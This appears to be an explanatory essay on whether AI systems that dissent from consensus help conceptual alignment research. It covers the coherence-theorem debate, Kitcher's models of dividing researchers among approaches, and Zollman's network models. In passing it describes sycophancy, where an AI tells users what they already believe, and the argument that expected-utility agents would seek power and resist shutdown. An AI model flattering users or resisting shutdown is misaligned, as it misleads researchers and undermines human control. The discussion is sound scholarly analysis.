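# The research value of AI systems that dissent from consensus in conceptual alignment research

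## Conceptual alignment research and what it means for an AI to dissent

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people supervising them. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something about the training, and measure whether the model now cheats less often. Other parts are closer to philosophy. Researchers argue about what kind of agent a very capable AI would be, whether a plan for controlling it could work even in principle, and which dangers deserve attention first.

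Philosophers of science have long argued that a research community does better when some of its members work on approaches most of the others reject. AI systems now collaborate on research, and they too can disagree with the prevailing view. Whether the argument applies to them depends on the kind of research and on what it means for an AI to disagree.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people check it. The easiest work to check has a single number to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Physics and biology are fuzzier, because someone has to judge whether an experiment was well conceived and what its result means. But researchers can keep testing their ideas with experiments, mathematicians can check proofs, and recognized experts mostly end up agreeing. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment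 research resembles this normal science, and he calls that part empirical alignment research. For some questions, though, people can only think and argue, and they can't later observe who was right. His paradigm examples are philosophy, futurism and certain political debates.

Conceptual alignment research is work on making AI systems safe that people have to judge by argument, because neither experiments nor formal proof can settle it. Carlsmith's examples include critiques of alignment approaches that nobody can yet test, attempts to clarify what agency and intelligence are, and threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might come to do serious harm. What counts as conceptual changes over time. Proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other began as conceptual work, but as models improved, researchers became able to test some of the ideas behind them.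 Einstein's theory of relativity is abstract, but it would not count as conceptual in this sense because it made predictions that physicists could check. Alignment work is conceptual if no test is available by the time someone has to decide whether to rely on it.

Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate mainly because people have disagreed about philosophy, politics and ethics much more widely and persistently than about the empirical sciences. Work that is harder to evaluate is also harder to automate, since developers improve an AI at a task by telling good output from bad, whether they train the AI on those judgments directly or just use them to iterate. With a human colleague, developers also have some evidence about the process behind the output, because they can often tell that she is honestly trying to do good research. That evidence is harder to get about an AI.

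Carlsmith hedges these claims. He notes that conceptual work might be easier to automate because it never has to wait for an experiment to finish, and he already found the models of 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. Researchers also disagree about how much the work matters. Carlsmith has met people who think it is basically the only kind of alignment research that counts and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that the path to safe superintelligence needs some of it.

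### An example: must capable agents maximize expected utility?

A dispute that has run for well over a decade shows what this kind of research looks like. It concerns how very capable AI agents would make choices. An agent maximizes expected utility if its choices fit the following pattern: each outcome $x_i$ has a number $u(x_i)$, its utility, and among the gambles on offer the agent picks the one with the highest average utility, weighted by probability,

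$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the standard explanation of why an AI would behave like that, starting with an example about pizza. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. He then accepts two free trades, first from pineapple to onion and then from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and is a penny poorer. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another strategy (keeping the mushroom slice and the penny) is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

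The coherence argument generalizes the pizza example. Its first premise is that any agent whose choices do not fit the expected-utility pattern is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which theorems supposedly establish. Its second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such systems will be expected-utility maximizers, at least as far as an observer can tell. People who accept this typically argue that AI could be dangerous, because such agents would probably seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

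In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the opening step. He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none of them establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of those axioms. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose money, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

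Thornley's main target is the Completeness axiom. An agent satisfies this axiom if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent that has to choose something can still lack a preference, and can do so in two different ways. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected-utility maximizer.

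A clever trader could try to exploit the gap in her preferences. Suppose she holds the egg and the dollar. She has no preference between that and the album, so she might swap them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she might swap again and lose a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule against taking any option that ranks strictly below one already turned down. Under this rule, she would refuse the egg alone because she has already given up the egg with the dollar. He argues that the rule protects an agent from every such trap and never requires it to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no circles, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

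John Wentworth and David Lorell answered a few months later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. One member ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. If the committee holds a mushroom pizza, the first member vetoes a swap to anchovy. If it holds anchovy, the second vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they have reason to sign a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. The probabilities are chosen so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The contract completes the committee's preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to turn itself into a utility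 maximizer. Wentworth had published the opposite view four years earlier and changed his mind in discussion with a colleague.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that it covered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that takes only the current trade into account. Wentworth and Lorell had listed a similar problem among the weak points of their argument: the committee members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

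Other critics dispute different steps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behavior fits some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above every other. On that view, coherence alone predicts very little. Adam Bales, in a paper that Riley Harris summarized for the Global Priorities Institute, rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that anyone could predict what an expected-utility maximizer would do.

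Thornley appears to be right about what the cited theorems state, and readers can check this by looking them up. One commenter called his title plainly wrong because the theorems do concern coherence of some sort, but that disagreement is mostly about a label. The wider question is whether a future AI system would keep gaps in its preferences or close them. No proof settles this without assumptions about how the system makes decisions, and no experiment can test it yet because the system does not exist. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from current language models, but the results are evidence about those models, not the future system. The wider question therefore belongs to conceptual alignment research, where argument has not yet settled it.

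### Which consensus?

To dissent is to dissent from something, and "the consensus" has at least three candidate meanings that are easy to run together.

Consensus can mean a surveyed majority, and philosophy has unusually good data of this kind. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 percent of those invited. Of the respondents, 79.5 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that an external world exists and can be known, and 59.2 percent favored compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if prior causes determine every event. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already decided what to put in them, 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one. So a philosopher who doubts the external world is clearly a dissenter, while one who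 takes one box belongs to a large minority. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that such figures are a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

Alignment researchers seldom have figures like these, and by "consensus" they more often mean a working assumption that people build on without defending it each time. The coherence argument is a fair example, though the evidence is rough. Thornley quotes fourteen papers and posts that, in his view, assert the theorems he denies, and he complains that the error stood for more than a decade. A commenter replied that almost none of those authors believes the strong claim he was attacking. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now includes posts on both sides. Without a survey, researchers can disagree about what the consensus is, and someone who tries to oppose it may be opposing a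 position that few people hold.

The third candidate is the view that appears most often in a language model's training text. This measure counts documents rather than researchers, so it may not match what researchers think. It gives a prolific author more weight than a careful one who publishes rarely, and it still counts a claim in full after its author has abandoned it (Wentworth's earlier post is still online). Popular retellings can also outnumber specialist discussions. "Consensus" is better reserved for the view or approach that most researchers on a question accept or work on, whether or not anyone has surveyed them. But how often a view appears in training text strongly affects what an AI will answer when asked.

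### Where a language model's answer comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to whichever word or fragment of a word comes next in a large body of writing. A model trained on many defenses of the coherence argument and a few attacks on it will tend to continue a bare question about the subject with a defense. Context can change this, since the model may draw on different literature when the same question is phrased like a forum post rather than in the style of a philosophy seminar.

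Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. Developers show it sample answers, collect judgments about which of two answers is better, and train it toward the preferred kind. This can move the model far from what was most frequent in the pretraining text, for example toward caution or toward laying out both sides. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply these judgments generally have to pick a winner and cannot record that two answers are incomparable. This bears on the example above because the format assumes Completeness.

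When the trained model answers a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, software draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers each time. The model's default answer is the one it gives most often when the wording of the question favors no particular answer.

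An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of a model share the same weights, so asking a hundred instances the same question means sampling a hundred times from the same probability distribution. If a model defends the coherence argument 80 percent of the time and attacks it otherwise, about twenty of the hundred instances will attack it. Repeating the test would produce a different group of about twenty, so the dissenting instances should not be treated as a minority school with its own reasons.

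Often something in the question pushes the model toward a particular answer. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who asks an AI for help with a research plan and gets a response that plays to the flaws in the developer's thinking, after which the plan fails. Sycophancy can produce false dissent as easily as the false agreement people usually worry about. A model that would have defended the coherence argument to Yudkowsky may fluently attack it for a user who mentions having just read Thornley. The model then dissents from the field's consensus only because it is agreeing with its user.

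### What an AI can dissent from

An AI can dissent by rejecting a conclusion, such as the claim that highly capable agents must maximize expected utility. This kind of dissent is the most visible and the easiest to count, since whether the AI accepts the conclusion is mostly a yes-or-no question.

A dissenting AI could also object to the method without disputing the conclusion. One commenter on Thornley's post wondered whether intelligence might be "useful monkey patches all the way down", a collection of shortcuts with no deep structure for the theorems to describe. Someone who takes that possibility seriously might still expect AI systems to look like utility maximizers, but would want evidence from how training shapes their choices and give little weight to theorems about idealized traders.

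An AI could also dissent about what to work on. Thornley proposed, in a contest entry, using incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist being shut down. That is a suggestion about what researchers should work on, and a researcher can pursue it without believing it will succeed. An AI could make similar suggestions while accepting all of the field's current conclusions.

A proposal can be useful to the field even if it is rejected. Wentworth explains in *Why Not Subagents?* that the counterargument to his older view had stayed undeveloped for more than a year because it did not seem a priority. Thornley's contest entry motivated him to develop it. Wentworth and Lorell rejected Thornley's proposal, but it led them to produce a worked-out argument, with its weak points listed, that the field would otherwise have had later or not at all.

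An AI collaborator might routinely offer researchers this kind of dissent, at a scale no human could match. That would be exploration, meaning work on approaches that the community has not yet tried or has dropped early. But if a thousand instances of one model all object that preferences can have gaps, researchers gain only one objection, which they could have read in 2023. It is therefore unclear whether dissent from AI systems adds exploration or repeats the same contrary answer many times.

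## Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers among rival approaches

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher built a simple mathematical model of when a research community benefits if some members work on an approach that everyone has good reason to think is worse. Much of the later literature starts from this model. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) opens with the end of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Almost every European chemist favored the theory in 1774, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that the evidence stood at 51 to 49 in its favor one morning in 1787, and that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed those figures at noon. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all of them would have worked on phlogiston before noon and on Lavoisier's chemistry once the news had spread.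 Anyone in charge of the community would have wanted some chemists working on each theory while the two were so close.

Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from dividing its researchers even when the evidence strongly favors one side. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it, and geologists now accept that continents move. Kitcher argues that geology was better off because du Toit persisted, even if he was unreasonable to do so.

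### The premises

In Kitcher's example, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that photographs give any one chemist a better chance of finding the structure, so they all take photographs. They never find it, because they could have found it only by building models.

Kitcher first assumes that the community wants the answer as soon as possible and doesn't care who finds it. He then gives each approach a success function $p(n)$ (he calls it a return function), the chance that the approach delivers the answer if $n$ people work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises with each person who joins, and levels off at the approach's chance of success with unlimited effort. Because it levels off, one more person eventually adds less to a crowded approach than to an empty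 one.

The last premise is that a researcher who is rational in the ordinary sense compares the approaches on their merits and picks the best, without considering how many others have picked it. If everyone agrees about the merits, everyone picks the same approach, and the community does worse than it would if it split. Kitcher admits that one could define a rational researcher as someone who makes whatever choice most improves the community's chances, but this avoids the problem only by requiring researchers to be altruistic.

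To simplify the algebra, Kitcher also assumes that the two approaches never both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances. He assumes too that anyone can tell whether an answer is correct.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) illustrates Kitcher's point with two theories competing to find the structure of DNA, one with a 70 percent chance of success and the other with 30 percent. Suppose that ten researchers face two approaches with those ceilings and these success functions:

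$$p_1(n)=0.7\,(1-0.5^n),\qquad p_2(n)=0.3\,(1-0.5^n).$$

The 0.7 is the chance that the first approach can work. If it can, each of the $n$ researchers on it has an independent 0.5 chance of finding the answer, so the chance that all of them miss it is $0.5^n$.

If all ten people work on the first approach, the community's probability of success is about 0.70. The tenth person adds less than 0.001 to that, but would add 0.15 by working alone on the second approach. Placing people one at a time where each adds the most gives the best split. The first person adds 0.35 on the first approach, and the next adds 0.175 there. The third goes to the second approach, adding 0.15 rather than 0.0875. Continuing this way puts six people on the first approach and four on the second, for a total probability of success of about 0.97.

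Kitcher gives the general solution for success functions of the form $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, where $k$ measures how quickly an approach responds to effort. With $N$ researchers, the best number on the first approach is

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Here $k=\ln 2$, and the formula gives 5.6, which rounds to six. A split is best whenever $\ln p_1-\ln p_2<kN$. This holds if the community is large, if the approaches respond quickly to effort, or if their ceilings are close.

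The argument can also fail when the problem is very hard. Suppose each researcher has a 5 percent chance, instead of 50 percent, of finding the answer by an approach that works. Putting all ten on the first approach then gives a 0.28 probability of success, while the six-to-four split gives 0.24. Even the tenth researcher adds more to the favored approach than to the other, because the favored approach is still uncrowded. People who cite Kitcher in favor of dissent seldom mention this case, but it follows from his formula.

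He also considers approaches that need a critical mass. If $m$ people are enough to bring an approach to its ceiling $c$, then for $n$ up to $m$

$$p(n)=c\,\frac{3n^2-2n^3/m}{m^2}.$$

In Kitcher's model, an approach's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as more researchers work on it. A community with enough researchers to bring both approaches to their maximum chance of success should split them between the two. If it has too few to do that for even one approach, it should put everyone on the better one.

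Choosing between theories is harder to model than choosing between methods, because a theory can come to look better without being true. Kitcher supposes that two theories have probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of being true, summing to 1. If everyone backs one theory at once, the community gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses $u_1$ if it is false. If the community splits, then with probability $p$ the true theory overcomes its known problems while its rival fails to, and the community gains a smaller amount $u_2$. Splitting is better when

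$$p\,u_2>(q_1-q_2)\,u_1.$$

For the chemists at 51 to 49, the right-hand side is $0.02\,u_1$, so even a small chance of settling the question justifies the split. At 70 to 30 it is $0.4\,u_1$, and justifying the split takes a much larger chance. This version of the argument assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is correct, which Kitcher calls a "very optimistic assumption". He concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible.

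### How competition for credit can produce the split

Nobody assigns scientists to approaches, so Kitcher asks what might spread them out, and his answer is ambition. Suppose that whoever finds the solution wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be that person. If an approach with $n$ researchers has probability $p(n)$ of succeeding, each of them has a $p(n)/n$ chance of winning the prize. Kitcher compares choosing an approach to buying a lottery ticket, which is worth less the more people hold one.

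In the example, each of the ten researchers on the first approach has a 7 percent chance of the prize. A researcher who moves to the second approach would have a 15 percent chance, so someone moves. Researchers keep moving until seven are on the first approach and three are on the second, when nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then about 96 percent, close to the best possible 97 percent and far above the 70 percent that ten disinterested truth-seekers would reach.

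Ambition is less effective at dividing researchers when approaches need a critical mass. Suppose there are twenty researchers, the ceilings are still 0.7 and 0.3, and each approach needs five people to reach its ceiling. If everyone is on the first approach, each researcher has a 3.5 percent chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone has a 3.1 percent chance, so nobody switches. If two switch together, each has a 5.3 percent chance, others then have reason to follow, and both approaches end up at their ceilings. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes approach takes the graduate students along.

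Real scientists compete under a harsher rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and almost none to someone who makes it a week later. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends this priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any reward scheme in science as a way to allocate researchers among research programs, and judges it by how much society benefits. A second discovery of the same structure is worth almost nothing to society, so a scheme that rewarded it would attract researchers to work nobody needs. Strevens also expects returns to diminish within a program, since researchers tend to answer the easy and interesting questions first. He argues that under these conditions the priority rule allocates researchers better than milder rules would.

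Strevens later examined how this can go wrong in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which looks at cases where one program attracts far more researchers than it should, for example because scientists share a bias toward a certain kind of work. Crowding makes the program less attractive, which slows the herding, but too many researchers still join. *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, by Heesen, models scientists who trade off a project's impact against its speed and chance of success, and finds that maximizing credit doesn't make their community particularly effective. By contrast, *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2022) shows that self-interested researchers would reach the social optimum under some unfair schemes, which give credit out of proportion to a project's importance and each person's contribution. Whether seeking credit helps the community seems to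 depend heavily on how credit is awarded.

It may also be unnecessary. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects that at 51 to 49 a sensible truth-seeker would suspend judgment and look into both theories, and that neglected areas attract curious people because they offer more to learn. This is a fair objection to the phlogiston story, but it is weaker in du Toit's case, where the evidence against drift seemed strong and few geologists were curious enough to pursue the theory.

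### What the model takes for granted

Kitcher assumes that ambitious researchers know the success functions and how many people are on each approach. They need this information to judge whether switching would benefit them. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, argue that such assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that scientists know what everyone else has chosen to work on. They relaxed the assumptions in computer simulations and found that under some conditions the outcome was qualitatively the opposite of the original.

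The ten-researcher example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose each researcher can see only two colleagues, both on the first approach. She believes that only three people, including her, are working on it, which would give her a 20 percent chance of the prize, against 15 percent if she goes alone to the rival. She and everyone else therefore stay on the first approach, and the community's chance of success returns to 0.70.

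Kitcher had anticipated part of this. He replied that scientists have a rough sense of when an approach is overcrowded, and that replacing rough judgments with exact numbers is a normal idealization in philosophy of science. This reply seems adequate if some people overestimate the crowding and others underestimate it, but in the example everyone underestimates it.

Errors in judging which approach is most promising can even help divide researchers among approaches, if different scientists make different errors. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's observation that scientists often disagree about which approach is most promising. If each pursues the one she thinks is most likely to succeed, they may spread out even if none of them is thinking about credit. Viola adds that they may instead all agree on the wrong approach.

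De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, question the assumption that researchers compete for one prize, which holds only if they share a standard that determines which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Fields often contain several standards, each with its own techniques and community, and newcomers have to put in a lot of work to join one. De Langhe and Greiff compare standards to computer operating systems, which become more useful as more people adopt them. Researchers who share a standard compete with one another, but they all benefit when it gains followers, because more people then care about their problems and the prize grows.

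If the two approaches belong to different standards and each prize grows in proportion to the number of followers, a researcher's expected reward changes from $p(n)/n$ to $p(n)/n \times n = p(n)$. Joining a crowd no longer lowers the expected reward, so everyone stays with the approach that has the most followers. De Langhe and Greiff conclude that Kitcher's results hold for a single standard but are not robust when there are several.

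The *Unified Model* offers a partial reply. In its model, a theory becomes more rewarding to work on as it gains adopters and less rewarding as contributions to it accumulate. If $A$ scientists currently work on a theory and they and their predecessors have made $P$ contributions, a further contribution is worth $A^\alpha/P$, where $\alpha$ measures the benefit of working together. Starting a new theory is always worth 1. With ten scientists and $\alpha=2$, another contribution after $t$ rounds is worth $100/(10t)$, so after about ten rounds a new theory is as attractive as the old one. In simulations, this produces cycles in which theories rise, dominate and lose their followers. Variety returns only after the rewards of working on the dominant theory have declined, which may be too late for a community with a deadline.

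### Ten AI instances that move as one block

These criticisms mostly concern whether self-interested people will divide themselves well among approaches without direction. AI instances have no careers to advance, so competition for credit won't spread them out, but whoever runs them can assign them to approaches. Strevens imagines a "Superintendent" who places every scientist according to a best guess about the success functions, and he remarks that even the US National Science Foundation has minuscule power by comparison. A researcher running a thousand AI instances has the Superintendent's kind of power over them. Viola stresses that human scientists are hard to reassign, because they have to learn a new method and abandon what they have invested in the old one. Reassigning an AI instance may take only a new instruction, if the model can follow it well.

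Instances of one model will tend to rate the approaches alike, so Goldman's source of variety is weaker among them. If nobody assigns them to different approaches, they may all choose the same one. How much harm this does depends on how many approaches the community is neglecting.

In the earlier example, the two approaches have ceilings of 0.7 and 0.3, and all ten human researchers work on the first. Ten AI instances are now added, each counting as one more researcher, and they always choose the same approach as each other. If this block joins the humans, the community's chance of success stays at about 0.70. If it takes the second approach, the chance rises to about 0.999. The best split of twenty independent researchers, eleven and nine, would add only 0.00005 to that. Correlation therefore barely lowers the chance of success here, because only one approach was neglected and the block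 covers it. The block plays the same role as Kitcher's laboratory, whose members all follow the director.

Now suppose there is one favored approach with a ceiling of 0.5, again with all ten humans on it, and ten neglected approaches with a ceiling of 0.05 each. At most one of the eleven can succeed. The community's chance of success is about 0.55 if the whole block works on a single neglected approach, and about 0.75 if one instance works on each. Correlation lowers the chance by 20 percentage points in this case because it leaves nine of the ten neglected approaches with no one working on them.

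Ambitious researchers would not have chosen the neglected approaches either. A human has a 5 percent chance of the prize on the favored approach and 2.5 percent on a neglected one, so nobody would leave until about twenty people were working on the favored one. Yet even without AI, moving six of the ten humans to six different neglected approaches would raise the community's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.62. An AI collaborator could be most useful in this kind of field, where each alternative is too unpromising to attract an ambitious person.

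But the advantage of spreading the instances out depends on the success functions. The table compares the approaches above with approaches that need a critical mass of five people. In every row, the ten humans stay on the favored approach.

| Where the ten AI instances work | One-in-two chance per worker | Critical mass of five |
|---|---|---|
| All on one neglected approach | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One on each neglected approach | 0.75 | 0.55 |
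| Each on a neglected approach picked at random | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Teams of four, three and three on three approaches | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Spreading the instances out individually works best if a lone worker can make progress. If an approach needs several workers before it yields anything, a few small teams do best, and spreading the instances out is barely better than keeping them in one group.

The figures so far assume that the humans do not switch approaches. If the AI instances are persuasive, some humans may follow them, and dissent from a block of instances helps the community only if enough people keep disagreeing with it. In the example with two approaches, the first five humans to join the block on the second approach reduce the community's chance only from 0.999 to 0.98, because the favored approach was overcrowded. If eight follow, the chance drops to about 0.83, and if all ten follow,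 it drops to 0.30, less than half the humans' chance without any AI. The fall is proportionally larger with ten neglected approaches, where the chance goes from 0.55 to 0.05 if every human follows the block onto a single one of them.

The figures also overstate the block's value by counting ten instances as ten researchers. Instances with the same weights may try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so ten of them could be worth little more than one. In the example with two approaches, a block worth a single researcher would bring the community to 0.85, not 0.999. That is still a large gain over 0.70, but one instance would achieve it without the other nine.

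### Unknown success functions and unrecognized success

Kitcher suggests that past results might supply the numbers in a success function. For example, chemists who have used two methods on many similar molecules can compare how often each one worked. Conceptual alignment research has no such record of successes. The philosopher Jamie Shaw thinks the difficulty is general. He argues that Kitcher and Strevens both unknowingly assume that people can predict the content of future research, and he proposes allocating research funds by lottery.

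Picking at random among the neglected approaches would do fairly well in the examples. It gives 0.70 in the first column of the table, only a little below the best assignment, and it requires a list of the approaches but no estimate of their prospects. Errors about the ceilings also make little difference. If the ten human researchers wrongly thought that the approaches with ceilings of 0.7 and 0.3 were equally good and split five to five, the result would fall by about 0.002. If the second approach's true ceiling were 0.01, sending four people to it would lower the result by about 0.001.

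Errors about how crowded the favored approach is can do much more harm. Take again the hard problem on which each worker has a 5 percent chance. If a block of ten instances joins the ten humans on the first approach, the community's chance of success is about 0.45. If the block takes the second approach, the chance is 0.40, so the community would do better with ten more workers who accept the consensus. Before asking an AI for dissent, researchers should ask whether more work on the favored approach would still achieve much. That is easier to judge than a full success function, though for conceptual questions it is still a guess. If instances are cheap enough to provide hundreds of effective workers, almost any approach becomes crowded and spreading out becomes worthwhile.

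Kitcher's assumption that people can recognize a correct answer is harder to replace. Chemists can check a proposed structure for a molecule against further measurements. Researchers have no such check when an AI instance working on a neglected approach produces an argument about how advanced agents will behave. If they hold different standards, as De Langhe and Greiff describe, they may not agree on whether the argument succeeds.

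Suppose one instance works on each of the ten neglected approaches, with a 50 percent chance of success if the approach can work. Each instance then has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a correct answer, so on average the ten produce 0.25 correct answers and 9.75 failures. If readers accept every correct answer but also a fifth of the failures, they accept about two wrong answers along with the 0.25 correct ones, so roughly one accepted answer in nine is correct. Running a thousand instances would produce a hundred times as many correct answers, but the proportion of accepted answers that are correct would stay the same. That proportion improves only if readers get better at rejecting wrong arguments or the instances produce fewer of them.

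## Transient diversity in Zollman's network models

In Kitcher's examples, somebody already knows how promising each approach is, but researchers usually find that out by working on the approaches. Once they have all dropped one, they stop learning about it. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, modeled this problem and introduced it with the history of research on peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine).

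The bacteriologists Bottcher and Letulle proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers. At about the same time, other researchers began to suspect excess acid. Researchers reported seeing spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans or other mammals at least four times before 1900. Doctors found in 1915 that antacids relieved the symptoms, and a first report of successful treatment with an antibiotic appeared in 1951, so both hypotheses were still viable in the middle of the century.

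In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that the earlier sightings came from contamination. Palmer had used a Gram stain, which shows the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but researchers used silver mainly on nerve tissue, so it would have been an unusual choice for stomach biopsies. Most of the field dropped the bacterial hypothesis. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

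By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that acid control relieved ulcers without curing them. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach the following year, and he and Barry Marshall published the finding in 1984. Colleagues who trusted Palmer's study didn't believe them. Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Gastroenterologists accepted the work after other groups replicated it, and the two men received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

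Zollman thinks hardly anyone in this story behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, the reports against it were small, and it was reasonable for each researcher to follow the stronger evidence. The field still spent about thirty years on the worse treatment. This version of the history comes mainly from Warren and Marshall themselves, and if researchers had other reasons for losing interest in bacteria, Palmer's study had less influence than this account suggests. Zollman's model doesn't depend on the history being accurate, though.

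### Two methods and a network of researchers

Zollman represents the researchers' choice as a bandit problem, a standard problem in statistics named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, which he can learn only by playing. If he always plays the machine that looks better, he wins more in the short run but learns nothing about the other. In the model, the machines are research methods, and each play is an attempt to apply a method to a case, which either succeeds or fails. Each method has a fixed success rate, and each attempt is independent of the others. Zollman grants that real theories don't quite fit this model, since a theory can run out of applications, or one success can open the way to others.

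Each agent has a belief about each method in the form of a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These work like a tally of successes and failures that starts from some initial values, which stand for the agent's first impression. The agent's estimate of the success rate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If she sees $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, Bayes' rule changes the tally to $\alpha+s$ and $\beta+n-s$. In every round, each agent makes $n$ attempts with the method that has the higher estimate, then updates on her own results and those of her network neighbors. She never tries the other method just to learn about it. Zollman defends this assumption by arguing that scientists earn rewards for present successes and that each would rather leave the exploring to others.

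Suppose that method A succeeds 80 percent of the time and method B 75 percent, and that agents make twenty attempts per round. One agent starts with a tally of 1 success and 2 failures for A, and 3 successes and 1 failure for B, so she uses B. Her only neighbor uses A. In each of the first two rounds, she gets 15 successes with B and he gets 16 with A. Her beliefs change as follows.

| | Tally and estimate for A | Tally and estimate for B |
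|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 and 2: 0.333 | 3 and 1: 0.750 |
| After one round | 17 and 6: 0.739 | 18 and 6: 0.750 |
| After two rounds | 33 and 10: 0.767 | 33 and 11: 0.750 |

After the second round she switches to A. Without the neighbor, her tally for A would have stayed at 1 and 2 forever, and she would have kept using B with no sign that anything was wrong.

The same two agents can also both end up wrong. Suppose the neighbor starts with 4 and 1 for A, shares her first impression of B, and has only 12 successes in his first round. He would get 12 or fewer about 3 percent of the time. His tally for A becomes 16 and 9, an estimate of 0.64, while her results give an estimate of 0.75 for B, so he switches to B. Nobody now uses A, so their estimates of it stop changing. Their estimates of B settle near the true 0.75, and neither agent has a reason to go back to A. Both have followed the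 evidence correctly, as most ulcer researchers did after 1954.

### Fewer connections or firmer beliefs

In Zollman's simulations the two methods are much harder to tell apart, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. Each agent makes 1,000 attempts per round. If one agent tries each method, the worse method has more successes in about 47 percent of rounds. The difference in their true rates reaches twice the standard error of the comparison only after roughly two million attempts with each method. The agents' starting values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers between 0 and 4. Zollman stops a run after 10,000 rounds and counts it as a success if every agent has found the better method.

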